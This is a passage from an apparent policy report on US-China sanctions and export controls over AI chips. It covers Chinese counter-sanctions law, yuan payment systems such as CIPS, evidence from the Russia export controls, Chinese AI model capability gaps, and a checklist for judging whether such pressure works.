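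However, China does not respond to every American measure in the same way. BIS released its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026 and listed Megaspeed on 23 November, but China extended the suspension of its minerals ban the next day. Both governments were trying to preserve the truce, and Xi was expected to visit Miami for the G20 summit in December.

### Chinese penalties for obeying foreign rules

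China can also put pressure on the banks, shippers and suppliers that carry out American measures. It has four main legal instruments for this.

| Instrument | Issued | What it does | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Rules | January 2021 | Let the Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with foreign measures that restrict Chinese trade with third countries | Order protecting five refineries, May 2026 |
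| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies | Damages against a Singapore shipping company |
| Decree 834 | March 2026 | Allows penalties for foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones | The ministry published investigation procedures in June 2026 |
| Decree 835 | April 2026 | Forbids compliance with foreign measures that the Justice Ministry declares improper | Findings against two EU subsidy investigations |

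Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) lists trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions among the penalties under Decree 834. Under Decree 835, the Chinese government can blacklist a foreign company, freeze its assets in China and stop Chinese companies from giving it data, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026). A company that has to obey a foreign measure can ask for an exemption.

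The first order under the Blocking Rules, issued on 2 May 2026, required companies to disregard American sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. The rules are poorly suited to countering a ban on sending American chips to China, because they protect China's trade with third countries. Decree 835 is broader, but the two findings in Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) concern the European Union.

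The case most relevant to the Affiliates Rule came from the Shanghai Maritime Court. BIS had listed a Chinese manufacturer but not its Hong Kong affiliate. A Singapore shipping company took on the affiliate's cargo, learned that some of it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua, and sent it back. The court ordered the shipping company to pay about 5 million yuan ($750,000) plus interest, and China's highest court published the case as a model.

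Casares-Lauritsen argues in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that companies face the greatest risk of such lawsuits when they do more than foreign law requires. A seller that refuses to ship an H100 without a licence can point to a specific American rule, but a bank that drops all its Chinese electronics customers cannot. If Chinese courts keep to this distinction, they will make de-risking more expensive. That would weaken American threats against banks, which work largely because banks avoid more business than the law requires.

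Beijing does not always give its own orders priority. Within days of the order on the refineries, China's financial regulator advised the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to all five refineries, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The regulator apparently still worried that the banks could face American penalties, even for lending in yuan.

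### Drafts on trade secrets and AI exports

On 26 October 2026, a week after the United States sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, China's Commerce Ministry published draft rules on trade secrets. According to Steptoe, the rules would let the ministry ban a foreign company from trading with China or investing there if it infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that endangered national interests. The ministry could act before any harm occurred. The company could win relief by stopping the infringement or paying compensation. The comment period ended on 24 November.

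Ten days before that draft, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. Exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

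These controls could make it harder for Chinese developers to accept American conditions. A developer that agreed to let a foreign laboratory test an unreleased model might need Beijing's permission to hand it over. Auditors might also face legal trouble, because Decree 834, according to Legal 500, lets the authorities act against supply-chain investigations that break Chinese law.

A developer that moves abroad may still be subject to Chinese control. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, was based in Singapore when an American buyer tried to acquire it. According to Steptoe, China barred the co-founders from leaving the country during its review and then blocked the sale.

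### A Hong Kong bank between two legal orders

Hong Kong's government enforces UN sanctions but not those imposed by individual countries, a position it repeated in August 2026 (El Financiero, *¿Por qué China y Hong Kong son ‘golpeadas’ por las sanciones*, 2026). The city's banking regulator told banks in 2020 that they had no obligation to comply with unilateral sanctions (The Standard, *Financial regulators try to calm sanctions fears*). A bank's contracts with its New York correspondent banks may still require it to comply.

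In 2021, Hong Kong's chief executive said that China's anti-sanctions law would soon apply there in some form (Zhao and Taylor, 2021). Even if the law does not apply in Hong Kong, Chinese courts can reach the staff and assets of a Hong Kong bank's mainland branches.

Suppose the United States blocks a Chinese developer, which then asks its Hong Kong bank to pay a Taiwanese server maker $20 million.

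| The bank's choice | Main American risk | Main Chinese risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in dollars through New York | A New York bank freezes the money, and the Hong Kong bank may face a penalty | The developer sues over the frozen payment |
| Settle in dollars inside Hong Kong | Secondary sanctions, if a US order covers the payment | Low |
| Pay in yuan | Secondary sanctions, if a US order covers the payment | Low |
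| Refuse to pay | Low | A lawsuit, seizure of mainland assets or official penalties |

If the servers contained restricted chips and the bank knew it, financing the sale could also violate General Prohibition 10, whatever the currency.

The risk from American penalties has been much larger so far. The Singapore shipping company's damages were tiny compared with BNP Paribas's penalty of nearly $9 billion. But a bank that depends on mainland customers could lose much more than a damages award if Beijing restricted its business there. Casares-Lauritsen also notes that neither OFAC nor BIS recognises foreign legal pressure as a defence in its penalty guidelines.

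A bank can sometimes satisfy both governments. In one case, a foreign company withheld about $11.9 million from a Chinese contractor that the United States had sanctioned. A court in Nanjing had the company's ship seized, the company obtained an OFAC licence to pay a guarantee into the court, and the two sides then settled. This took time, though, whereas a New York bank has to block a payment as soon as it recognises a sanctioned party's name.

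In a harder case now before courts in Beijing and Shanghai, a Chinese company called Haiyue is suing two American banks for blocking about $40 million in transfers in 2023. American law required the banks to block the transfers, so the judgments may show whether a bank can be liable in China for doing only what that law required.

Chinese sanctions may also deter banks abroad from handling payments for sanctioned groups. In August 2026, Beijing sanctioned Human Rights in China, an American organisation. A month later, the London branch of Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia returned a payment the organisation had made to a British business. The bank refused to explain why, according to Human Rights in China's *London Bank Issues Unexplained Cancellation of HRIC Payment Following China Sanctions* (2026). The timing suggests a link to the sanctions, but the bank may have had another reason.

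### Paying without dollars

The best-developed way for a Chinese company to avoid dollars is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles payments in yuan. Suppose a developer in Shanghai owes the Taiwanese server maker about 133 million yuan ($20 million).

1. The developer's bank debits its yuan account and sends an instruction through CIPS.
2. CIPS moves the yuan to a bank that has direct access to the system and acts for the server maker's bank.
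3. The server maker's bank credits the server maker.

No New York bank sees the developer's yuan payment to the server maker. But the server maker probably has to pay for its chips in dollars. If it exchanges the yuan for dollars, its later payment to the chip supplier may go through New York under the server maker's name, without the developer's.

CIPS handled 180.2 trillion yuan ($26.4 trillion) in 2025, according to China Daily (2026), and 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, according to Bloomberg calculations reported in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026). It is still much smaller than CHIPS, its American counterpart, which carries more than $2 trillion a day. CIPS averaged $133.5 billion a day in March 2026, its busiest month up to then, according to FXC Intelligence (2026).

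The yuan's main weakness is that foreign companies have limited uses for it. At the end of March 2025, the main offshore markets held only about 1.6 trillion yuan in deposits, according to the PBOC, China's central bank. China also restricts the movement of money across its borders, so a seller with more yuan than it needs to buy Chinese goods may find it hard to invest or exchange the rest.

Companies can also use another local currency, such as the Thai baht or Malaysian ringgit, without going through CIPS. This works well if the seller buys a lot from the country whose currency it receives. Otherwise, a bank has to exchange the money, and converting through dollars is often the cheapest way to exchange one smaller currency for another.

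Central banks are trying to make such exchanges easier. On mBridge, a platform that China helped develop, banks in different countries can pay each other in digital currencies issued by their central banks, without SWIFT or a New York correspondent. The largest of these currencies, China's digital yuan, had been used for payments worth 14.2 trillion yuan ($2 trillion) by September 2025. The average payment was only about $60 (Ledger Insights' *China’s digital yuan CBDC processes $2 trillion. mBridge scale revealed* (2025)), which suggests that most were everyday purchases. Twenty-six institutions have since agreed to join the digital yuan's international centre directly, according to HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026). Platforms like these still have too few foreign banks and sellers.

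Stablecoins are digital tokens that a private issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. People can send them without a correspondent bank, and FinCEN's allegations against the exchange MEXC suggest that large sums can move this way. However, the main issuers can freeze tokens and keep much of their reserves in American assets, which gives them good reason to cooperate with Washington. A server maker paid $20 million in tokens would also need an exchange willing to convert them into bank deposits.

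The United States can act against the companies that run these alternatives. In October 2026 the Treasury designated A7, a Russian payment network already under sanctions, as a transnational criminal organisation. The Business Times' *The cost of keeping Hong Kong and Singapore financially open* notes that A7 denies helping Iran.

### A few billion dollars or the whole of world trade

A Chinese developer needs only a payment system that can carry its own purchases, whether or not the yuan replaces the dollar in world trade, and CIPS already has the capacity. Megaspeed and Company-1, the largest buyers in the American smuggling investigations, together bought about $7 billion of hardware over roughly three years, which is about 5 percent of what CIPS carried on an average day in March 2026.

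The purchases would also be hard to pick out by size. FXC Intelligence counted about 36,000 CIPS transactions a day that month, so the average payment was about $3.7 million. A $20 million server order would be only about five times the average.

Finding a seller is harder. Nvidia and the large server makers have to follow American export rules whatever currency they are paid in. A reseller in South-East Asia may accept yuan, but if its own supplier insists on dollars, it needs dollars to restock. China's CIPS payment system can therefore hide the developer from American banks without removing dollars from the supply chain. The reseller's or manufacturer's bank is then most likely to notice something wrong.

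The yuan could replace the dollar in world trade only if exporters that do little business with China accepted it, kept their savings in it and could exchange large amounts at short notice. Beijing would probably have to relax its capital controls, which would make it harder to stop money from leaving China in a crisis.

### Do frequent sanctions weaken the dollar?

Critics of frequent sanctions argue that each use of the dollar to punish a country gives companies and governments a reason to prepare for the next one. The loan data on Russia support this argument, since the United States and its allies lost some of their control over foreign lending while most Russian borrowers were still free of sanctions. So does the shift to yuan among banks in Belarus. CIPS also set a daily record of 1.22 trillion yuan in April 2026, which Báo Mới links to tensions in the Middle East and the yuan's relative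 stability.

China's leaders also want to protect their banks. In June 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng promised new legal protection for finance, as Ma reported in *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions* (2026). Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, thinks the growing number of banks connected to CIPS may matter more than its annual turnover, because those banks can move payments to CIPS whenever they need to. By this reasoning, a threat could lose much of its force before many companies stopped using dollars.

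Sceptics can point to how little has changed worldwide. The yuan ranked only fifth in SWIFT's figures for August 2026, with 3.26 percent of payments by value, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). Growth in CIPS payments also slowed from 43 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2025, although trade tensions rose that year. Dariusz Kowalczyk of the bank BBVA suggests that CIPS may already have reached most of the markets that were easy to connect. Kowalczyk attributes this year's growth to China's promotion of the system and to rising trade and investment, neither of which depends on companies fearing sanctions.

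However, SWIFT's figures miss some yuan payments. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that the governor of China's central bank puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6 to 7 percent when payments through CIPS and within banks are included. The governor has an interest in a high figure, but even 7 percent would leave the yuan far from replacing the dollar.

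The evidence favours the critics in heavily sanctioned countries and the sceptics in the world as a whole. For a Chinese AI developer, the most important question is whether sellers in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia will accept yuan, which neither global figure shows. Even a few sellers who do could matter a great deal, because a small rival quickly reduces leverage in Clayton and colleagues' model.

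Washington can probably limit the damage by keeping its measures narrow. Blocking one developer gives that developer's bank and suppliers a reason to avoid dollars, while threatening a large Chinese bank would give millions of customers who have nothing to do with AI the same reason.

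## Judging whether the pressure worked

Even a narrow measure has drawbacks, so a government needs to know what it gains. Officials who call a measure effective may mean any of five results, each of which can occur without the next: intermediaries comply by refusing business, the target pays more, it obtains less, the shortage reduces what it can do, or it eventually changes its conduct.

| Result | Data that would show it | Other possible causes |
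|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries comply | Refused payments, cancelled orders, a fall in direct exports | Companies leave because of war or bad publicity |
| The target pays more | Its price per unit, compared with what other buyers pay | Its own demand has grown, or it buys better goods |
| It obtains less | Quantities, adjusted for quality | It is using up a stockpile, or needs less |
| Its capability falls | Weapons built, or scores on tests of AI models | Poor management, or rivals that improve faster |
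| Its conduct changes | Compliance with a specific demand | It had its own reasons to change |

The right test depends on the aim. A ban on chip sales can succeed without changing anyone's conduct, but a licence that requires safety testing fails if the developer does no testing, however much it pays for its chips.

An evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the measure. The usual method is to find something similar that the measure did not affect, such as the price other countries pay for the same product. Researchers have done this for Russia in much more detail than for Chinese AI.

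### Who kept supplying Russia

Western exporters largely complied. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared EU exports of sanctioned and other goods, to Russia and elsewhere, before and after the 2022 invasion. The embargoes cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by an estimated 93 percent. These are 50 types of goods, including chips and navigation equipment, that Russia uses in weapons or needs to make them.

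Some Western goods still reached Russia through other countries. An increase in Turkish exports to Russia does not prove this, because Turkish factories may have replaced German suppliers. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, therefore compared ten Russia-friendly countries, including China and Turkey, with neutral ones. They used trade data for 2021 to 2023 on 44 military goods to check whether each country exported any of each product to each destination.

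Suppose the share of friendly countries' products that go to Russia rises by 22 percentage points, and the share that go to other destinations rises by 1. For neutral countries, the increases are 1 and 0. The estimate is then:

(22 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 20 percentage points

Those figures are invented, but the actual result was almost the same, at 19.8 points for military goods. It was 12.3 points for non-military goods. Western countries also became 4.5 points more likely to export military goods to the friendly countries than to neutral ones, as we would expect if the goods were passing through to Russia. Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan report re-exports separately. Their chance of re-exporting military goods to Russia, relative to neutral countries, was 13.5 points higher in 2022 than before the war, but only 1.7 points higher in 2023, perhaps because enforcement had improved.

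This is good evidence that evasion took place but a poor measure of its scale, because a shipment of ten chips counts the same as one of ten thousand. Friendly countries may also have sold Russia more of their own products for political reasons, and the comparison with neutral countries would not correct for this.

Estimates in dollars suggest that re-exports were a small part of the trade. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that extra EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 equalled about 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia, although the share was much higher for some products. Ito's data, which run to 2024, also show limited re-exporting. Russia mostly replaced Western goods with goods from new suppliers, especially China. Customs checks that stop re-exports through countries such as Kazakhstan cannot stop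 Chinese factories from selling their own products to Russia.

### Higher prices and smaller quantities

Russia's new suppliers charged more. Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland studied trade in machinery and mechanical appliances, including many goods that arms factories need. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), they found that the price of controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods that China sent elsewhere. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that in data from 14 countries, the price of controlled goods rose by 75 percent while other prices stayed level. RBC-Ukraine describes the 75 percent figure as a median.

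Price increases this large make the value of trade misleading. Value is price multiplied by quantity, so it can rise while the buyer receives less. By 2024, Russia was spending 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but receiving 13 percent fewer. The price of a bearing had therefore roughly doubled:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

An analyst who looked only at the dollar figures would have concluded that the controls had failed and that Russia had many more bearings.

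The Kyiv School of Economics tracks prices for all 50 high-priority goods. The July 2026 edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) estimates that Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid in 2025, a premium of about 300 percent. But across all its suppliers, Russia paid an estimated premium of less than 50 percent over the world price for most of the war.

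Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks. If China sells a part for $5 to most customers and $20 to Russia, and the world price is $15, Russia pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price. Russia also bought some electronics from other countries at little or no premium.

The sanctions may not account for the whole premium. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products or smaller quantities. Russia's war industry would also have bid up prices even without sanctions. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim and warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices and combine different products. They also found no immediate rise in the premium after Executive Order 14114, although many foreign banks had stopped handling Russian payments.

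In *Working Around Sanctions*, published by the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) examined why prices rose. They compared the price of the same product from the same country when it went to Russia and when it went elsewhere, before and after the invasion. Russia's import prices rose by about 13 percent relative to other buyers'. Transport and insurance accounted for about 3 points of this, and sellers' own prices for about 9. Prices did not rise more for products that countries appeared to be re-exporting than for other products. Emlinger and Lefebvre conclude that sellers raised their profit margins because they had less competition.

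For strategic goods from countries without sanctions, the increase was 122 percent, and transport mattered much more. Sellers' prices rose by about 45 percent, and the ratio between the price at the Russian border and the price at export rose by about 53 percent. Multiplying the two gives the total:

1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22

Some of that gap may reflect false declarations, because the calculation compares what Russian importers reported with what foreign exporters reported.

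Part of Russia's loss was also in quality, which a price index can hide. In 2021, goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost on average 78 percent more than the same types of goods from elsewhere. Switching to cheaper suppliers limited the rise in Russia's average import price, but it probably got worse machines as a result.

### Did Russia obtain less?

The Kyiv and CEPII studies appear to conflict. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though Russia needed more of them for the war. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that by 2023 new suppliers had fully replaced the lost volume for 73 percent of these products.

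Part of the explanation may be that CEPII's figure counts every product equally. Suppose a country imports nine kinds of component worth $10 million each and a tenth worth $200 million. If imports of the nine recover completely and imports of the tenth fall by 80 percent, new suppliers have made up the loss for 90 percent of the products, but total imports have fallen by 55 percent.

The data also differ. CEPII used Russian import declarations where it could. The Kyiv tracker relies on what exporting countries report, and traders who fear sanctions have a reason to name a destination other than Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues suspect that many goods declared for Central Asia were shipped through Russia and stayed there. The Kyiv figure therefore probably overstates the loss, although quantities must have fallen by more than value wherever prices rose. Russia very likely obtained fewer of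 the most valuable electronic components, but it is unclear how many fewer.

Computer-controlled machine tools are the only category in the Kyiv tracker in which Russia's imports grew, and Russia paid China a premium of nearly 300 percent for them in 2025. Arms factories use these machines, so Russia appears to have accepted the price to expand production.

None of these studies measures how many missiles Russia would have built without the controls. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. Kilcrease rates the controls a failure because they did not deny Russia the technology to sustain the war. Russia has not ended the war, so the controls have not changed its conduct. They did raise its costs, and Ukrinform quoted a senior Western official who called it "a pretty good outcome" that Chinese companies were overcharging Russia.

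### Computing supply and costs in China

For Chinese AI, some evidence suggests that intermediaries are complying. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Bloomberg, reported in late November 2026 that Asian data centres had spare computing power after the United States tightened its rule on rentals. This suggests that operators are turning Chinese customers away, though some may have built more than they needed. Earlier controls were widely evaded. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

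Developers also seem to be getting less computing power than they want. Zhipu has reportedly postponed some model releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A company may blame a delay on chips when the problem is its model, so an evaluator would want to see its cancelled contracts. The evaluator should also measure supply in H100-equivalents instead of the number of chips, and count the hours developers use them.

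There is less evidence on cost. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, and that developers responded by using permitted chips and building more efficient models. The size of the cost increase is harder to estimate. The smuggling cases suggest a premium of roughly a third, but that figure comes from small purchases by universities. A large developer might pay less per chip, or more if it needed thousands at once.

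### How far behind are Chinese models?

Capability is easier to measure because anyone can test a published model. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

Measures differ on whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's results showed it widening, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found it narrowing in cybersecurity. Recent Chinese models performed about as well on narrow tasks as leading American ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas open models had been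 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. The gap was somewhat larger on long tasks.

Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from October that the gap in LiveBench scores had shrunk from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent. But in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading American one scored 65.

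| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Clark, July 2026 | Chinese open models and leading closed ones, in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mint, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
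| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 against 65 |

A difference in scores cannot be converted directly into months. Two very different models may both score above 80 on an easy test, so the 3 percent gap may reflect how easy LiveBench is as much as how capable DeepSeek is. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' standing. Some results are based on very little data, such as CAISI's preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's cybersecurity ability, which came from a single set of 41 tasks.

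Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that talk of China catching up often confuses ambitions with achievements, and that general tests consistently put Chinese models months behind. Measures of the gap in months support this, and also suggest that one impressive release or one bad month is weak evidence of a trend.

It is much harder to show that the controls caused the gap. Epoch AI's average begins in 2023, after the first chip controls, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. American developers also have more money, and Chinese ones have reportedly narrowed the gap by distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the gap at three to six months in September and says it could grow to about nine, but it attributes the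 possible increase to the loss of both distillation and rented chips.

The rule on rented computing can have had very little effect on the November scores, because the models tested that month finished training before it took effect. Its effect should appear in models released during 2027.

An evaluator could prepare now by recording which developers depend on rented chips. Suppose those developers took four months between major releases before the rule and take seven afterwards, while developers that use domestic chips go from five months to six. The rule's estimated effect is then a two-month delay. With only a handful of developers, though, one failed training run could produce the same result.

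The controls have affected developers' conduct by changing which chips they use. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which makes it less vulnerable to American pressure. No one has tested whether the controls could make a developer accept a safety duty.

### Would higher costs delay a well-funded developer?

Suppose a developer buys two-thirds of its computing at the normal price and a third at 1.75 times that price. Its average cost rises by 25 percent:

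(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1.75) = 1.25

The price increase in the example comes from Russia's experience with controlled goods, and the share comes from Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, so the example does not describe any particular company.

A developer that had planned to spend $2 billion on computing would need another $500 million. A company that can raise money as Zhipu did, with about $9 billion in two rounds in 2026, could pay the difference and keep to its schedule.

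A developer with a fixed budget would get only 80 percent of the computing it had planned, because 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If its budget doubles every year, it will be able to afford the original amount about four months late:

log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 years

Four months is more than half of the average gap Epoch AI measures. But the calculation assumes that the developer cannot raise more money, cut other spending or train more efficiently.

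A chip shortage would hurt a rich developer more than higher chip prices. If a training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days and the developer can find only 6,000, the same work takes 150 days. Extra money helps only if someone has more chips to sell. For the largest Chinese developers, an evaluator should therefore give more weight to the quantity of computing than to its price. Higher chip prices are more likely to hurt start-ups, but a price war in a market with more than 1,100 Chinese language models would strain their finances even without controls.

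### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Those who think the controls slowed China have to explain two Chinese successes. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip that the controls should have made nearly impossible to produce, and in 2025 DeepSeek released a model that seemed comparable to the best American ones. Kilcrease replies that both relied partly on foreign technology. The phone's chip was probably made with stockpiled machines and with tools just below the legal limits, at higher cost and lower quality. DeepSeek had powerful American chips. With unrestricted access, both companies would probably have advanced faster.

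Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which Beijing had struggled to provide. Private companies preferred American products because they worked better. Once these companies could no longer rely on American products, they had to try domestic suppliers, which could improve by working with demanding buyers. Industry sources told Kilcrease that many new Chinese firms were entering the markets for chipmaking tools and design software.

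Beijing was already committed to replacing foreign technology, however, and continued to promote domestic chips after the Trump administration relaxed some controls. Part of the industry's growth would have happened without the controls. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing Chinese suppliers of controlled products with Chinese suppliers of products that Beijing also subsidised but Washington never controlled. If the controls sped up the industry, the suppliers of controlled products should have grown faster after 2022.

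The pressure could both slow developers and speed the growth of a new chip industry, because the two effects occur over different periods. A developer feels the loss of Nvidia's chips within months, while a new chip industry may take a decade to mature. This account fits the evidence best so far. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, but its revenue from AI chips is growing quickly. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence for the acceleration, which could outweigh the early losses only if it produced large numbers of competitive chips.

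### Four attempts to deny technology

Kilcrease's study includes four American campaigns to deny technology to a rival.

| Campaign | Rating | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | Mixed | Allies disagreed about what to restrict and often enforced the rules weakly |
| Huawei and ZTE, from 2018 | Mixed | Washington never settled on an aim |
| Chinese AI and chips, from 2020 | Success | A few firms in friendly countries controlled the key products |
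| Russia, from 2022 | Failure | Many firms sold the goods, and China kept supplying them |

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on common lists of restricted goods, but any member could veto an addition. The Soviet Union still obtained much Western technology, but it was much worse at building on that technology than at copying it, which limited the damage. China has shown that it can turn foreign technology into competitive industries, so leaks to China could do more damage.

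In the Huawei case, officials variously seemed to want to protect American networks, punish sanctions violations, slow the company down or destroy it. Huawei lost customers in rich countries but kept its share of the world telecommunications market by selling more in China and developing countries. Whether the pressure worked depends on which of those aims it is judged against.

Kilcrease finds that control of a real chokepoint mattered most in these four cases, and that enforcement was weak in all of them. Offering to lift the restrictions mattered less than it does in other kinds of sanctions, because Washington did not expect the targets to change their goals.

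The ratings also depend on how much each campaign aimed to achieve. The Russian controls did rather well by the narrower standard of raising costs and reducing supplies. The AI controls are rated a success mainly because China has not been able to make the most advanced restricted products itself. If the aim had been to prevent Chinese companies from building models within a year of the American frontier, the controls would have failed. Kilcrease also published these ratings before Kimi K3 appeared.

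### Defining failure in advance

Kilcrease therefore wants governments to write down a "theory of failure" before they act, stating when they will accept that a measure is not working. It should cover two kinds of failure. The pressure may do little economic damage, in which case better enforcement might help. Or it may do a lot of damage without producing the political result, in which case the government may need a different policy, and more sanctions could just add costs. Kilcrease also recommends reviewing every campaign annually.

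American policy on AI has no agreed definition of success. Some supporters of tighter controls want a bigger lead over China so that American developers can slow down for safety without falling behind. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer. Without a target, supporters can argue for more controls however large the lead becomes.

A government might decide now that the rule on rented computing will have failed if, at the end of 2028, Chinese developers still rent more than half as much advanced computing abroad as they did in October 2026. It might set a separate failure condition for capability, such as a gap that stays under four months on two named tests for a full year. These thresholds are examples, but either would be harder to explain away than a general promise to slow China down.

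An evaluator could work through this checklist:

1. Before the measure starts, record its aim, the result that would show success, the deadline and the conditions for failure.
2. Collect at least a year of earlier data, and choose a comparison group that the measure will not affect.
3. Record quantities and quality as well as spending. For AI, use H100-equivalents and hours of use.
4. Compare records from both ends of the trade, since either side may have a reason to lie.
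5. Separate smuggled or re-exported goods from goods made by new suppliers.
6. Check when each model was trained before crediting a measure with its weaknesses.
7. Use the same tests of capability every time, and report results that disagree.
8. Subtract the costs to the sender and its allies, including lost sales, retaliation and lawful customers who lost their bank accounts.
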